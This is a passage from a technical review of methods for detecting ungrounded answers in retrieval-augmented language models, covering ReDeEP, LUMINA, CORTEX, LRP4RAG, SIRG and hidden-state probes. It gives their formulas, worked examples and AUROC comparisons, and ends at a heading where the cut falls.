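Every head has an external context score, but ReDeEP uses only the heads that rank highest as copying heads. The standard eigenvalue test needs a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or 32,000 of each for Llama-2. Sun and colleagues use a less compute-intensive estimate based on the trace, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so a positive trace suggests that most of them are positive.

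The trace can be misleading because one large eigenvalue can outweigh several small ones. The eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 add up to 7, although three of the four are negative. Sun and colleagues add a check that uses the Gershgorin circle theorem. For each row of the matrix, the theorem defines a circle centred on the diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one of these circles. They collect the edges of the circles and count the outliers among them. They then rank the heads twice, by fewest outliers and by largest trace, and add the two ranks.

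The second ranking uses the absolute value of the trace, so a head with a strongly negative trace would rank as high as one that copies strongly, even though the negative trace would suggest that it suppresses the tokens it attends to.

### How the scores differ between grounded and ungrounded answers

Sun and colleagues first examined Llama-2-7B's answers in the RAGTruth training data. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the average external context score was higher in grounded answers than in ungrounded ones. Heads with higher copying scores tended to show a larger gap (correlation 0.41), and their external context scores tended to track the labels more closely (correlation 0.46). Both relationships are moderate; copying scores account for about 17% of the variation in the gap.

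The 1,006 heads are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because their scores are not independent. The heads differ only in which context tokens they select, and each selection is compared with the same state of the current token. If that state is far from the passage as a whole, nearly every head's score falls. The averages also pool RAGTruth's three tasks. Llama-2-7B made errors in 86% of its Yelp descriptions but in only about half of its other answers, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the tasks.

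A low external context score could mean that a head attended to the wrong part of the passage, or that it attended to the right part and the information was lost later. To find out which is more common, Sun and colleagues took ungrounded spans written by Llama-2-7B and identified the source chunk that received the most attention as the model wrote each one. GPT-4o judged this chunk to be the relevant one in 77.5% of cases, so they concluded that the model usually loses information after attending to it. If so, a detector that only checks where heads attend would miss most errors.

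That conclusion is less certain for baseless additions, the most common errors in RAGTruth. When the model writes "free of charge" about the bridge, the passage has no correct place for a head to attend to. GPT-4o also received an explanation of the error before judging the chunk, which may have made it more likely to find a connection.

As expected, the parametric knowledge scores were higher for ungrounded answers, especially in the later layers. Sun and colleagues call the later FFNs with the strongest correlations "Knowledge FFNs". They also intervened on heads and FFNs to test for a causal link.

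In another comparison, Sun and colleagues selected grounded answers to questions that the model could also answer correctly without documents. These answers had higher external context scores and lower parametric knowledge scores than ungrounded answers, which they take as support for their account. However, the model had the relevant knowledge, so a pure measure of recall might have been high. The parametric knowledge score may therefore respond to something else, such as how much the prediction still has to change in the later layers.

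### Combining the scores for tokens and chunks

The token version of ReDeEP adds up the parametric knowledge scores of the chosen FFNs and subtracts the external context scores of the chosen heads:

token score = α × (sum of parametric knowledge scores) − β × (sum of external context scores)

A higher result means the token is more suspect, and the response's score is the average over all its tokens. In practice, α stays at 1 and only β varies.

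We can combine the earlier examples using one FFN, one head and β = 0.2. An FFN score of 0.147 and a head score of 0.89 give 0.147 − 0.2 × 0.89 = −0.03. If the head score is −0.18 instead, the result is 0.18. The FFN score is the same in both cases, but the token is more suspect in the second because it does not resemble the passage.

The chunk version divides the passages and the answer into short segments. For each answer segment, a head's average attention determines which passage segment to compare it with. A separate embedding model, which converts text into vectors, measures how similar the two segments are. The parametric knowledge score is averaged over the tokens in each segment. Sun and colleagues introduced this version to save time and preserve more of the meaning. *InterpDetect* (2025), a later detector that uses both scores, computes them only for chunks. Working with chunks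 makes ReDeEP more like a text-only checker, since the generator's attention is used only to choose which texts to compare.

*LUMINA* measured ReDeEP's average time per answer at 0.72 to 1.17 seconds on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

### Detection results

The next table gives the AUROC that Sun and colleagues reported for ReDeEP and four other detectors that use internal signals. SEP and SAPLMA are classifiers trained on hidden states, and ITI is a classifier trained on the outputs of attention heads. EigenScore samples several answers and measures how much their internal representations differ.

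| Detector | RAGTruth: Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Dolly (AC): Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, tokens | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.688 | 0.723 | 0.670 |
| ReDeEP, chunks | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.842 | 0.735 |
| SEP | 0.714 | 0.809 | 0.700 | 0.607 | 0.710 | 0.516 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 | 0.803 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.605 | 0.502 |
| ITI | 0.716 | 0.805 | 0.653 | 0.549 | 0.551 | 0.501 |
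| EigenScore | 0.605 | 0.664 | 0.650 | 0.679 | 0.721 | 0.661 |

ReDeEP has the highest score in every column, but its lead on RAGTruth is small. On Llama-2-7B it scores 0.746, compared with 0.716 for ITI and 0.729 for RAGAS, a text-only method. The test set has 450 answers per model, so the standard error of an AUROC this size is about 0.02. A lead of 0.03, or the lead of 0.016 on Llama-2-13B, could therefore be due to chance. The lead is wider on Dolly (AC), at 0.07 to 0.12, but that dataset is so small that classifiers such as SAPLMA and ITI have very little training data.

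Other researchers got similar results for ReDeEP on RAGTruth. Chen and colleagues reran the chunk version and got 0.747 for Llama-2-7B and 0.798 for Llama-2-13B. *LUMINA* reports 0.727 and 0.806 for the same two models, as well as 0.750 for Llama-3-8B and 0.762 for Mistral-7B.

Some baselines look stronger in the reruns. For length-normalised entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about its tokens, Sun and colleagues report 0.591 on both Llama-2 models. Their results for this baseline and three others are identical to four decimal places across the two models, so the 13B column probably repeats the 7B results by mistake. *LUMINA* reports 0.696 for length-normalised entropy on the 7B model, 0.768 on the 13B model and 0.761 on Mistral, where ReDeEP scores almost the same.

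On HalluRAG, entropy scored higher than ReDeEP for all three models that *LUMINA* tested: 0.910 against 0.677 for Llama-2-7B, 0.783 against 0.765 for Llama-2-13B, and 0.919 against 0.787 for Mistral. The exact figures are uncertain because the published precision and recall imply that each model had only about 80 test answers, of which 10 to 20 were ungrounded. Still, the gaps for Llama-2-7B and Mistral are large.

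ReDeEP also did poorly on TRIVIA+, a question-answering dataset that Chen and colleagues built with much longer passages, some over 90,000 characters. Its AUROC was 0.593 with Llama-2-7B and 0.600 with Llama-2-13B. Part of the reason is that ReDeEP stores the full attention matrices, which grow with the square of the text's length. On a graphics card with 95 GB of memory, 14% of the answers were too long for the 7B model and 22% for the 13B model, so Chen and colleagues gave them a neutral score of 0.5. Another possible reason is that other models wrote all the answers in TRIVIA+, so Llama-2 served as an observer model.

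### What each score contributes

Sun and colleagues also tested the two scores separately. These are the AUROC results on RAGTruth:

| Version and model | Parametric knowledge only | External context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, Llama-2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Tokens, Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Tokens, Llama-3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |
| Chunks, Llama-2-7B | 0.618 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
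| Chunks, Llama-2-13B | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.824 |
| Chunks, Llama-3-8B | 0.608 | 0.692 | 0.729 |

Using both scores always works best, as the confounding argument predicts, but any two imperfect signals that make different errors would probably give the same result. How much each score adds varies. In the token version, adding the parametric knowledge score to the external context score improves the result by only 0.009 to 0.019. It adds more in the chunk version, including 0.10 on Llama-2-13B. In the chunk version on Dolly (AC), however, Llama-3-8B scored 0.733 with parametric knowledge alone and 0.735 with both, so the external context score added only 0.002.

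A larger set of signals may do better. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) uses eighteen signals from an observer model. For each of seven observer models, its best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.814 and 0.837, which the paper compares with ReDeEP's 0.746. However, the two tests differ because the newer detector learns from labelled examples and its test pools six generators, and pooling can raise AUROC.

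### Results within each task

All the RAGTruth results above pool the dataset's three tasks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* separates them and gives these AUROC values for the token version of ReDeEP:

| Task | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.636 | 0.650 | 0.597 |
| Yelp descriptions | 0.395 | 0.668 | 0.508 |
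| News summaries | 0.577 | 0.534 | 0.559 |
| All tasks together | 0.732 | 0.818 | 0.753 |

Every model's pooled result is better than its result on any single task. This is possible because Yelp descriptions contain errors much more often than the other answers. A detector that gives all Yelp descriptions high scores will rank many ungrounded answers above grounded ones, even if it cannot distinguish grounded descriptions from ungrounded ones.

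The same paper tested a rule that flags every Yelp description and nothing else. On Llama-2-7B, this rule had an AUROC of 0.712, not far below the 0.733 and 0.746 of ReDeEP's token and chunk versions. Its correlation with the labels was 0.449, higher than their 0.398 and 0.420. Within the three tasks, logistic regression on the hidden states of one well-chosen layer scored between 0.638 and 0.690, while ReDeEP scored between 0.395 and 0.636.

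As published, ReDeEP is a weak detector within any single task, though it might do better with settings specific to each task. Most of its apparent accuracy on RAGTruth could come from recognising the type of task. The other detectors in the pooled comparison have the same advantage, so their pooled scores are also a poor guide to performance within a task.

### SEReDeEP: replace word predictions with estimates of uncertainty

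Wang (2025) argues in *SEReDeEP* that ReDeEP depends too much on the wording of an answer. Two answers with the same meaning can have quite different hidden states, and Wang reports that their scores sometimes differ by more than 50%. SEReDeEP keeps ReDeEP's overall formula but bases both scores on semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty about meaning.

To calculate semantic entropy, a researcher samples several answers to a question and groups those that entail each other, so that "It opened in 1998" and "1998" count as one meaning. The entropy depends on how the answers divide among the groups. If all ten samples give 1998, the entropy is 0. If seven give 1998 and three give 1996, it is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or 0.61 nats.

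Sampling many answers is slow, so SEReDeEP uses the method behind SEP, one of the baselines above. A logistic regression probe estimates, from a single hidden state, the probability that semantic entropy is high. Wang trained these probes with entailment judgments from two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted two answers as equivalent only when both models agreed.

The new parametric knowledge score is the absolute difference between the probe's estimates before and after an FFN. If the estimate rises from 0.35 to 0.60, the score is 0.25. For the context score, SEReDeEP compares the estimate for the current token with the estimates for the context tokens that an attention head attends to most. It expresses the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average.

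The z-score formula subtracts the context score, so a token with much higher estimated uncertainty than the passage counts as better grounded. This is puzzling because high semantic entropy is normally a warning sign.

Wang compared the detectors on three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and reported these AUROC values:

| Detector | RAGTruth: Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | HalluRAG: Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
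|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.604 | 0.608 |
| ReDeEP | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.707 | 0.693 |
| SEReDeEP | 0.782 | 0.703 | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.712 |

SEReDeEP improves on ReDeEP by at most 0.025, and by almost nothing on Llama-3. It also needs more preparation, because probes must be trained for each generator. Wang trained them on answers from RAGTruth and HalluRAG, the two datasets used for testing.

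Another experiment in the same paper makes these small gains uncertain. Wang combined ReDeEP's two original scores, which should give the same result as ReDeEP. On RAGTruth with Llama-3, the combination reached only 0.727, compared with 0.783 in the main results. For Mistral, replacing only the context score gave 0.743, better than the 0.703 of the complete SEReDeEP. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that semantic entropy improves both scores.

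### Choosing heads and layers

Using ReDeEP requires choosing how many copying heads and FFNs to include and the value of β. Sun and colleagues chose these separately for each model and dataset, using validation data. Each cell below lists the number of heads, the number of FFNs and β.

| Version and dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, RAGTruth | 1, 10, 0.2 | 2, 17, 0.6 | 3, 30, 0.4 |
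| Tokens, Dolly (AC) | 4, 3, 0.2 | 4, 5, 0.6 | 1, 1, 0.1 |
| Chunks, RAGTruth | 3, 4, 0.6 | 9, 3, 1.8 | 2, 5, 1.2 |
| Chunks, Dolly (AC) | 7, 3, 1.6 | 11, 3, 0.2 | 1, 1, 0.1 |

The settings follow no clear pattern. For Llama-2-13B, the best β in the chunk version is 1.8 on one dataset and 0.2 on the other. For Llama-3-8B, the token version uses 30 FFNs on RAGTruth and only one on Dolly (AC). The model has 32 FFNs, one per layer, so using 30 is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few late FFNs cause excessive recall.

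One of *LUMINA*'s main objections to ReDeEP and SEReDeEP is that such extensive tuning limits their use on new models and datasets. Wang also used different settings for each combination of model and dataset. For Mistral, SEReDeEP uses three heads and two FFNs on RAGTruth but five heads and 15 FFNs on HalluRAG.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* tested ReDeEP with settings chosen for a different dataset. With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP scored 0.754 on RAGTruth with settings chosen for RAGTruth and 0.723 with settings chosen for Dolly (AC). On Dolly (AC), its score fell from 0.622 with Dolly (AC) settings to 0.501 with RAGTruth settings, which is no better than guessing, though the dataset is small. Chen and colleagues class ReDeEP as unsupervised because it doesn't train a classifier, but applying it to a new model or dataset still requires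 labelled answers to choose its settings.

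## Third approach: measure how much the documents change the model's predictions

ReDeEP estimates a passage's influence from a few heads and FFNs, which researchers must choose again for each model and dataset. A more direct test is to remove the passage, or swap it for another, and see how much the model's predictions change. The prediction should change a lot if the model relied on the passage to write "1998", but only a little if "free of charge" was just a likely ending.

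*Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (2023) uses an early version of this idea for dialogue systems that answer from a document:

score = ln(probability of the response with the document ÷ probability without it)

Suppose a model gives "1998" a probability of 0.8 with the bridge passage and 0.1 without it. The score is ln 8, or 2.08. If "free" has a probability of 0.30 with the passage and 0.25 without it, the score is only 0.18. The score is negative if the passage makes a word less likely, as the passage should for "1996".

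### A passage can support an answer without changing it

Suppose the model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1998. It might then give "1998" a probability of 0.8 with or without the passage, so the score is zero even though the passage supports the answer.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods for this problem. Each method ranks the parts of a context by how much the output changes when the context changes. They fine-tuned models on known text to teach them some of the facts in the context, then compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning. On Llama-3-8B, the agreement was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. The methods also failed to distinguish passages the model had trained on from passages it had not. Fine-tuning can change a model in other ways, which may explain some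 of the disagreement. Trinh and colleagues did not test the detectors described below, but any detector that measures a passage's effect on the output could have the same weakness.

The opposite error is also possible. A passage about a footbridge probably makes "free of charge" more likely than a passage about tax returns would, even though neither mentions a toll. A large effect is therefore evidence that the model used the passage, but it doesn't prove that the passage supports what the model wrote.

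### LUMINA: compare predictions under real and random documents

The detector LUMINA swaps the retrieved documents for those of another example in the dataset. It keeps the question and the answer so far, and compares the model's two predictions for the next token. The context score is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between probability distributions that takes into account how similar the tokens are:

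context score = Σ *P*(*u*)*P*(*v*)*k*(*u*, *v*) + Σ *Q*(*u*)*Q*(*v*)*k*(*u*, *v*) − 2 Σ *P*(*u*)*Q*(*v*)*k*(*u*, *v*)

*P* is the prediction with the real documents, and *Q* is the prediction with the random ones. Each sum runs over all pairs of tokens *u* and *v*. The cosine kernel *k* is ½ × (1 + the cosine similarity of the two tokens' embeddings), so it is 1 for identical tokens and 0.5 for unrelated ones.

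Suppose the model is about to write the year and considers only two tokens:

| | 1998 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| *P*, with the bridge passage | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *Q*, with a random passage | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The two years are similar tokens, so we assume a cosine similarity of 0.8, which makes *k* 0.9. The three sums are 0.982, 0.958 and 0.934, and the score is 0.982 + 0.958 − 2 × 0.934 = 0.072. If the same change in probability had occurred between two unrelated words, the score would have been 0.36, five times as high. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ReDeEP uses, would be the same in both cases.

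This property is a drawback for dates, amounts and names, which are often where an answer most depends on its source. A passage that changes the predicted year may score low because the tokens for the two years are similar. However, *LUMINA* reports that well-tuned kernels of another type gave similar results in tests.

In practice, the detector uses only the 100 most likely tokens, which hardly affects the results. The choice of random documents also matters little. Across five choices, the standard deviation of the results was below 0.0025.

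### LUMINA: how late the prediction settles

LUMINA's second score, the information processing rate, is meant to measure recall from memory. It rests on the idea that a model is drawing more on stored knowledge if its prediction settles only in the later layers. The logit lens gives a probability at each layer for the token that the model finally ranks first:

shortfall = 1 − (probability at this layer ÷ final probability), or 0 if this is negative

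rate = sum of (layer number × shortfall) ÷ sum of (layer number ÷ entropy at that layer)

For example, a model with three layers before the last one might give "1998" a final probability of 0.8, while the lens gives it 0.08, 0.4 and 0.8 at those three layers. The shortfalls are 0.9, 0.5 and 0, so the numerator is 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0 = 1.9. If the entropies are 2, 1 and 0.5, the denominator is 1/2 + 2/1 + 3/0.5 = 8.5, and the rate is 1.9/8.5 ≈ 0.22.

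Doubling all the entropies would double the rate, even if the prediction settled at the same point. The score therefore partly measures how uncertain the middle layers are. This seems to be useful, because when *LUMINA* tested the two parts of the formula separately, the entropy part had the higher AUROC on all four models, though using both was better still.

The detector then multiplies the rate by the probability of the token the model wrote, divided by the probability of its top choice. It combines the two scores with equal weight and averages the result over the answer:

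token score = 0.5 × internal knowledge score − 0.5 × context score

Equal weights were best for two models and close to the best for the other two, so LUMINA needs little tuning.

The formula handles errors badly when they come from sampling an unlikely token. Suppose the model samples "1996" in the example above, although "1998" is nine times as likely. The context score is still 0.072, because it doesn't depend on which token the model picks. But the internal knowledge score is a ninth of what it would be for "1998", so the wrong year looks less suspect than the right one, at least at that step.

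### Detection results for LUMINA

The next table compares the AUROC of LUMINA with that of ReDeEP and of length-normalised entropy, which needs no second set of documents. The values come from *LUMINA*.

| Dataset and model | LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.768 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.707 |
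| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.761 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-7B | 0.915 | 0.677 | 0.910 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-13B | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.919 |

On RAGTruth, LUMINA scores 0.04 to 0.05 higher than ReDeEP on the two Llama-2 models and about the same on the other two. On HalluRAG it scores much higher than ReDeEP, but on Llama-2-7B plain entropy does just as well. LUMINA's advantage over entropy there is clearer in average precision (0.757 against 0.681). The HalluRAG gaps are imprecise because the test sets are small.

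HalluRAG should suit this approach. Its facts are newer than the models' training data, so a model usually can't give a grounded answer without the passage. The problem that Trinh and colleagues describe should therefore seldom arise. But entropy also does well on HalluRAG, so the errors in that dataset may be easier to detect.

LUMINA's scores vary by task, so its pooled RAGTruth results may be inflated, like ReDeEP's. GPT-5 classified 50 ungrounded answers that the detector had missed and attributed 64% of the misses to generally low scores on news summaries. Most of a summary is usually grounded, so averaging over the answer can hide one false statement. *LUMINA* recommends evaluating each task separately.

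### What LUMINA assumes about the documents

LUMINA assumes that the retrieved documents are correct, relevant and sufficient to answer the question. If they are not, a good answer can look ungrounded. Suppose the documents contain nothing useful and the model replies that it can't answer. The reply is appropriate, but the documents may have had little effect on it, and the detector may flag it. GPT-5 attributed 24% of 50 false alarms to poor documents and 32% to wrong labels in the dataset.

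To test this assumption, the researchers removed 0 to 30% of the sentences from the real documents. They also added 0 to 30% of the real documents' sentences to the random documents, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Average precision on RAGTruth fell by more than 0.1 for Llama-2-13B but was stable for the other three models. For Llama-3-8B, it even rose when sentences were removed from the real documents.

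The test covers incomplete documents better than irrelevant or false ones. Its results are also hard to interpret because the human labels refer to the full documents. If the missing sentence gives the opening year, the detector's input no longer supports "1998", but "1998" is still labeled as grounded.

LUMINA has to run the text through the model twice, once with each set of documents. It still took only 0.54 to 0.88 seconds per answer, less than ReDeEP on every model.

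### CORTEX: compare hidden states with and without the documents

CORTEX, the detector by Furumai and colleagues, applies the same idea to hidden states and scores individual tokens. An observer model reads the question, the documents and the finished answer, then reads the question and answer again without the documents. For each answer token, CORTEX subtracts one last-layer hidden state from the other:

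change = state with documents − state without documents

The change is a vector, so it can show both the direction and the size of an effect. A small neural network learns from labelled tokens which changes are associated with ungrounded text. LUMINA needs no such training, but it can use only the size of the effect.

This method can miss grounding when an answer repeats information from the documents, because the observer is given the whole answer both times. Suppose the bridge answer ends with another sentence, "It has been open since 1998." Even without the passage, the observer has "1998" from the first sentence. The passage may therefore make little difference to its prediction of the second "1998", which would then look ungrounded.

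CORTEX corrects for this by calculating how much the documents changed the earlier answer tokens that the current token attends to:

residual = change − sum over earlier answer tokens of (attention to the token × its change)

Suppose for simplicity that each change is a single number. The first "1998" has a change of 3. The second has a change of 0.5 and puts 0.8 of its attention on the first, while the other tokens it attends to have changes near zero. Its residual is 0.5 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.9. An ungrounded word might also have a change of 0.5 but attend only to tokens that the documents barely affected, so its residual would stay near 0.5. The classifier receives both the change and the residual, so it can learn to distinguish these cases. But the correction could also hide errors, because an ungrounded word may attend to grounded ones, as "free" might attend to "cyclists".

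### Smooth the labels over spans

Ungrounded text usually comes in spans of several tokens, but a classifier that scores tokens separately can flag some tokens in a span and miss others. CORTEX therefore adjusts each token's score using the scores of its neighbours. It assumes that each token has the same label as the one before it with probability 0.993, then calculates each token's probability of being ungrounded across all possible sequences of labels.

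Suppose the words "free of charge" have raw scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. Considering only these three tokens, smoothing raises the score of "of" from 0.4 to 0.98. But if a token with a score of 0.9 sits between two tokens with scores of 0.1, smoothing lowers it to 0.11. This removes many false alarms, but it could also hide a real one-token error, such as a wrong year in an otherwise grounded sentence. Furumai and colleagues also note that smoothing can merge separate errors into one long span.

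### Detection results for CORTEX

Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on the question-answering part of RAGTruth with three observer models. They compared it with the hidden-state classifier SAPLMA and with RAGLens, which uses sparse features extracted from the model's internal representations. The main comparison gives smoothed scores for CORTEX and raw scores for the others. On Llama-3.1-8B, average precision is 0.39 for SAPLMA, 0.43 for RAGLens and 0.57 for CORTEX. An appendix gives the others the same smoothing:

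| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B: raw | Smoothed | Qwen3-8B: raw | Smoothed | Mistral-7B: raw | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.389 | 0.491 | 0.418 | 0.508 | 0.403 | 0.497 |
| RAGLens | 0.427 | 0.519 | 0.458 | 0.507 | 0.424 | 0.526 |
| CORTEX | 0.518 | 0.569 | 0.534 | 0.594 | 0.486 | 0.547 |

CORTEX is the best detector in every column, so comparing the two sets of hidden states seems to help. But much of its lead in the main comparison comes from smoothing. On Llama, it leads RAGLens by 0.14 there, but by only 0.05 when both are smoothed. On HalluRAG, smoothed RAGLens is slightly ahead of smoothed CORTEX with two of the three observers.

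An ablation on Qwen3-8B adds the components one at a time. The change in hidden states alone has an average precision of 0.473, compared with 0.418 for SAPLMA's single set of states. Adding the residual raises it to 0.534, and smoothing raises it to 0.594. Each of the three steps therefore accounts for about a third of the gain over SAPLMA.

CORTEX can also score a whole answer by taking the highest score of any token in it. On RAGTruth, this gave an average precision of 0.689 for Llama, below RAGLens's 0.733, and 0.760 for Qwen, above RAGLens's 0.668. The two methods were level for Mistral. Unlike RAGLens, CORTEX did not train on answer-level labels for this test.

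CORTEX needs little compute once the labels exist. Extracting the states, training the classifier and testing it took about 20 minutes on one graphics card for nearly 6,000 RAGTruth answers. Detailed labels are harder to obtain. Furumai and colleagues know of only one public RAG dataset, RAGTruth, with human labels detailed enough for this purpose.

### Trace influence back to parts of the passage

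Removing all the documents shows whether they affected the model's predictions, but not which parts did. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) scores each context sentence separately, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and suggests flagging an answer as "low-evidence" if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. But removing one sentence at a time can miss repeated information. If two sentences give the opening year, removing only one may leave the predictions unchanged.

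Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the layers from the model's score for the token it chose, without removing anything from the input. At each step, it divides a unit's relevance among the unit's inputs according to how much each contributed. If a unit computed 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and has a relevance of 5, the first input receives 3 and the second receives 2. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, up to small numerical corrections. At the input layer, every context token has a relevance for every token in the answer.

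*LRP4RAG* (Hu, He et al., 2024) used these values to detect ungrounded answers. In 989 RAGTruth answers from each of two Llama models, the context usually had more relevance when the answer was grounded. Average relevance alone was a weak detector, however. With the best cut-off the paper lists, it classified about 60% of the 7B model's answers correctly and 59% of the 13B model's. Calling every 13B answer grounded would have been right 60% of the time.

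LRP4RAG therefore adds a further step, which differs between its two versions. The first version gives the relevance values to an ordinary classifier. The second keeps the 20% of context sentences with the highest relevance and prompts a language model to pick the most important sentences. The language model then compares the two selections with each other and with the answer, and classifies the answer as grounded or ungrounded.

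LRP4RAG's second version correctly classified 73.4% of the 7B model's answers and 71.7% of the 13B model's. The most accurate alternative, a fine-tuned language model, reached 61.6% and 64.9%. The F1 scores in the same comparison are misleading because, judging by the published accuracies, LRP4RAG's second version counts grounded answers as the positive class, while the prompted and self-checking baselines count ungrounded ones.

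LRP4RAG also reached 77.2% and 76.2% on answers that two Qwen2.5 models gave to prompts from Dolly-15k, a general instruction dataset, compared with 73.1% and 71.1% for SEP. GPT-4 labeled these answers by comparing each with a reference answer, so the labels measure correctness more than groundedness. In one example, a user asks what a bird looks like, and the model replies with sentences from the passage about the bird's endangered status. GPT-4 labeled this reply a hallucination, although the passage fully supports it.

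Much of the accuracy comes from the language model's reading. On the smaller Qwen model, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 70.2% without the check that compares the language model's own selection of sentences with the answer, and to 71.5% without the check that compares the high-relevance sentences with the answer.

### A graph of sources for each part of the answer

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, argue that LRP4RAG loses detail when it combines the relevance values for all the tokens in an answer. Many tokens, such as "the" and "which", only link other words and depend mostly on the words just before them. The researchers propose that ungrounded text appears when a model produces meaningful content the way it normally produces linking words, relying on the words it has just written instead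 of the passage.

Their detector, SIRG, works in four steps:

1. It divides the context and the answer into fragments, usually sentences or lines, and identifies the meaningful words in each.
2. For each answer fragment, it averages the relevance values of the meaningful words. An earlier fragment's relevance is then the highest value among its own meaningful words.
3. It links the answer fragment to the most relevant earlier fragments, which can come from the context or from the answer itself.
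4. A fine-tuned version of AlignScore, a small model that judges whether two texts agree, reads the answer fragment with its sources and decides whether it is grounded.

In the bridge case, the answer's second sentence might link to its first sentence and to the passage's sentence about pedestrians and cyclists. Neither mentions fees, so AlignScore should reject "free of charge". SIRG flags the whole answer if the share of rejected fragments exceeds a chosen limit.

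| Data | SIRG: F1 | LRP4RAG: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 7B | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RAGTruth, Llama 13B | 81.8% | 75.9% |
| Dolly-15k, Qwen2.5-3B | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| Dolly-15k, Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% | 80.8% |

These F1 scores treat grounded answers as the positive class. Accepting every RAGTruth answer would therefore score about 65% for the 7B model and 75% for the 13B model, so LRP4RAG's 75.9% is hardly better than using no detector. SIRG's results are better, but it is unclear how much the relevance values contribute. On the 13B model, SIRG worked best with 15 source fragments per answer fragment. RAGTruth's question-answering contexts are short, so 15 fragments probably give AlignScore most of the passage.

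The links seem to reflect influence on the model. In a test on 100 samples, Hu, Li and colleagues added or removed fragments in order of relevance, and the most relevant ones changed the output most.

Both detectors are slow because LRP needs a backward pass through the model for every token in the answer. Hu, He and colleagues measured 0.131 seconds per token for this step, about three times as long as generating the token. On average, LRP4RAG took 13.7 seconds per answer with a classifier and 21.2 seconds with a language model.

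## Fourth approach: train a classifier on hidden states

The lookback ratio, ReDeEP's two scores and LUMINA's distances are each based on a theory of how ungrounded text arises. Each reduces the model's computation to a few numbers that fit its theory and discards any other evidence. A probe instead learns from labelled examples which combinations of values in a hidden state occur with ungrounded text. CORTEX also learns from labels, but it needs hidden states computed both with and without the documents, while an ordinary probe needs only one set.

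Hidden states are promising because every attention head and FFN adds its output to them. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) argue in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* that these states hold information a separate checker could not easily get from the text, such as how confident the model was. The drawbacks are that the classifier needs labeled data and will learn anything that separates the two classes, whether or not it relates to the source.

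### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe is linear, and building one takes five steps:

1. Run each prompt and answer through the model and save the hidden states. The answer can already be finished, and the model can be an observer, as in the Grounding Probe of Rathmayr and colleagues.
2. Choose a layer, usually by training a probe on each one and comparing them on held-out answers.
3. Choose the tokens. A probe can score every token separately, or it can score a whole answer from its last token's state or from an average over all its tokens.
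4. Give each state a label, 1 for ungrounded and 0 for grounded.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the labelled states.

The trained probe then computes:

*z* = weight 1 × number 1 + weight 2 × number 2 + … + constant

probability of being ungrounded = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*)

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and training gives the weights 1.5 and −1.0 and the constant −0.5. If the state at "free" is (0.5, −1.2), *z* is 0.75 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.45 and the probability is 0.81. If the state at "1998" is (−0.8, 0.4), *z* is −2.1 and the probability is 0.11.

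The choice of tokens matters because errors are often short. Only three of the 15 words in the bridge answer are ungrounded, so averaging over the answer dilutes their signal. Using the last token avoids this only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to it. CH-Wang and colleagues also point out that the signal may appear before the error, when the model is already heading towards an unsupported claim, or after it, once the model has processed what it wrote.

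Their probes read 80 positions in Llama-2-13B, one after the attention heads and one after the FFN in each of its 40 layers. Performance generally peaked between layers 10 and 20, but for news summaries it rose again and was highest at the end of the network. Probes reached 95% of their best score as early as layer 4, so part of the signal may be fairly simple.

### Why probes memorise

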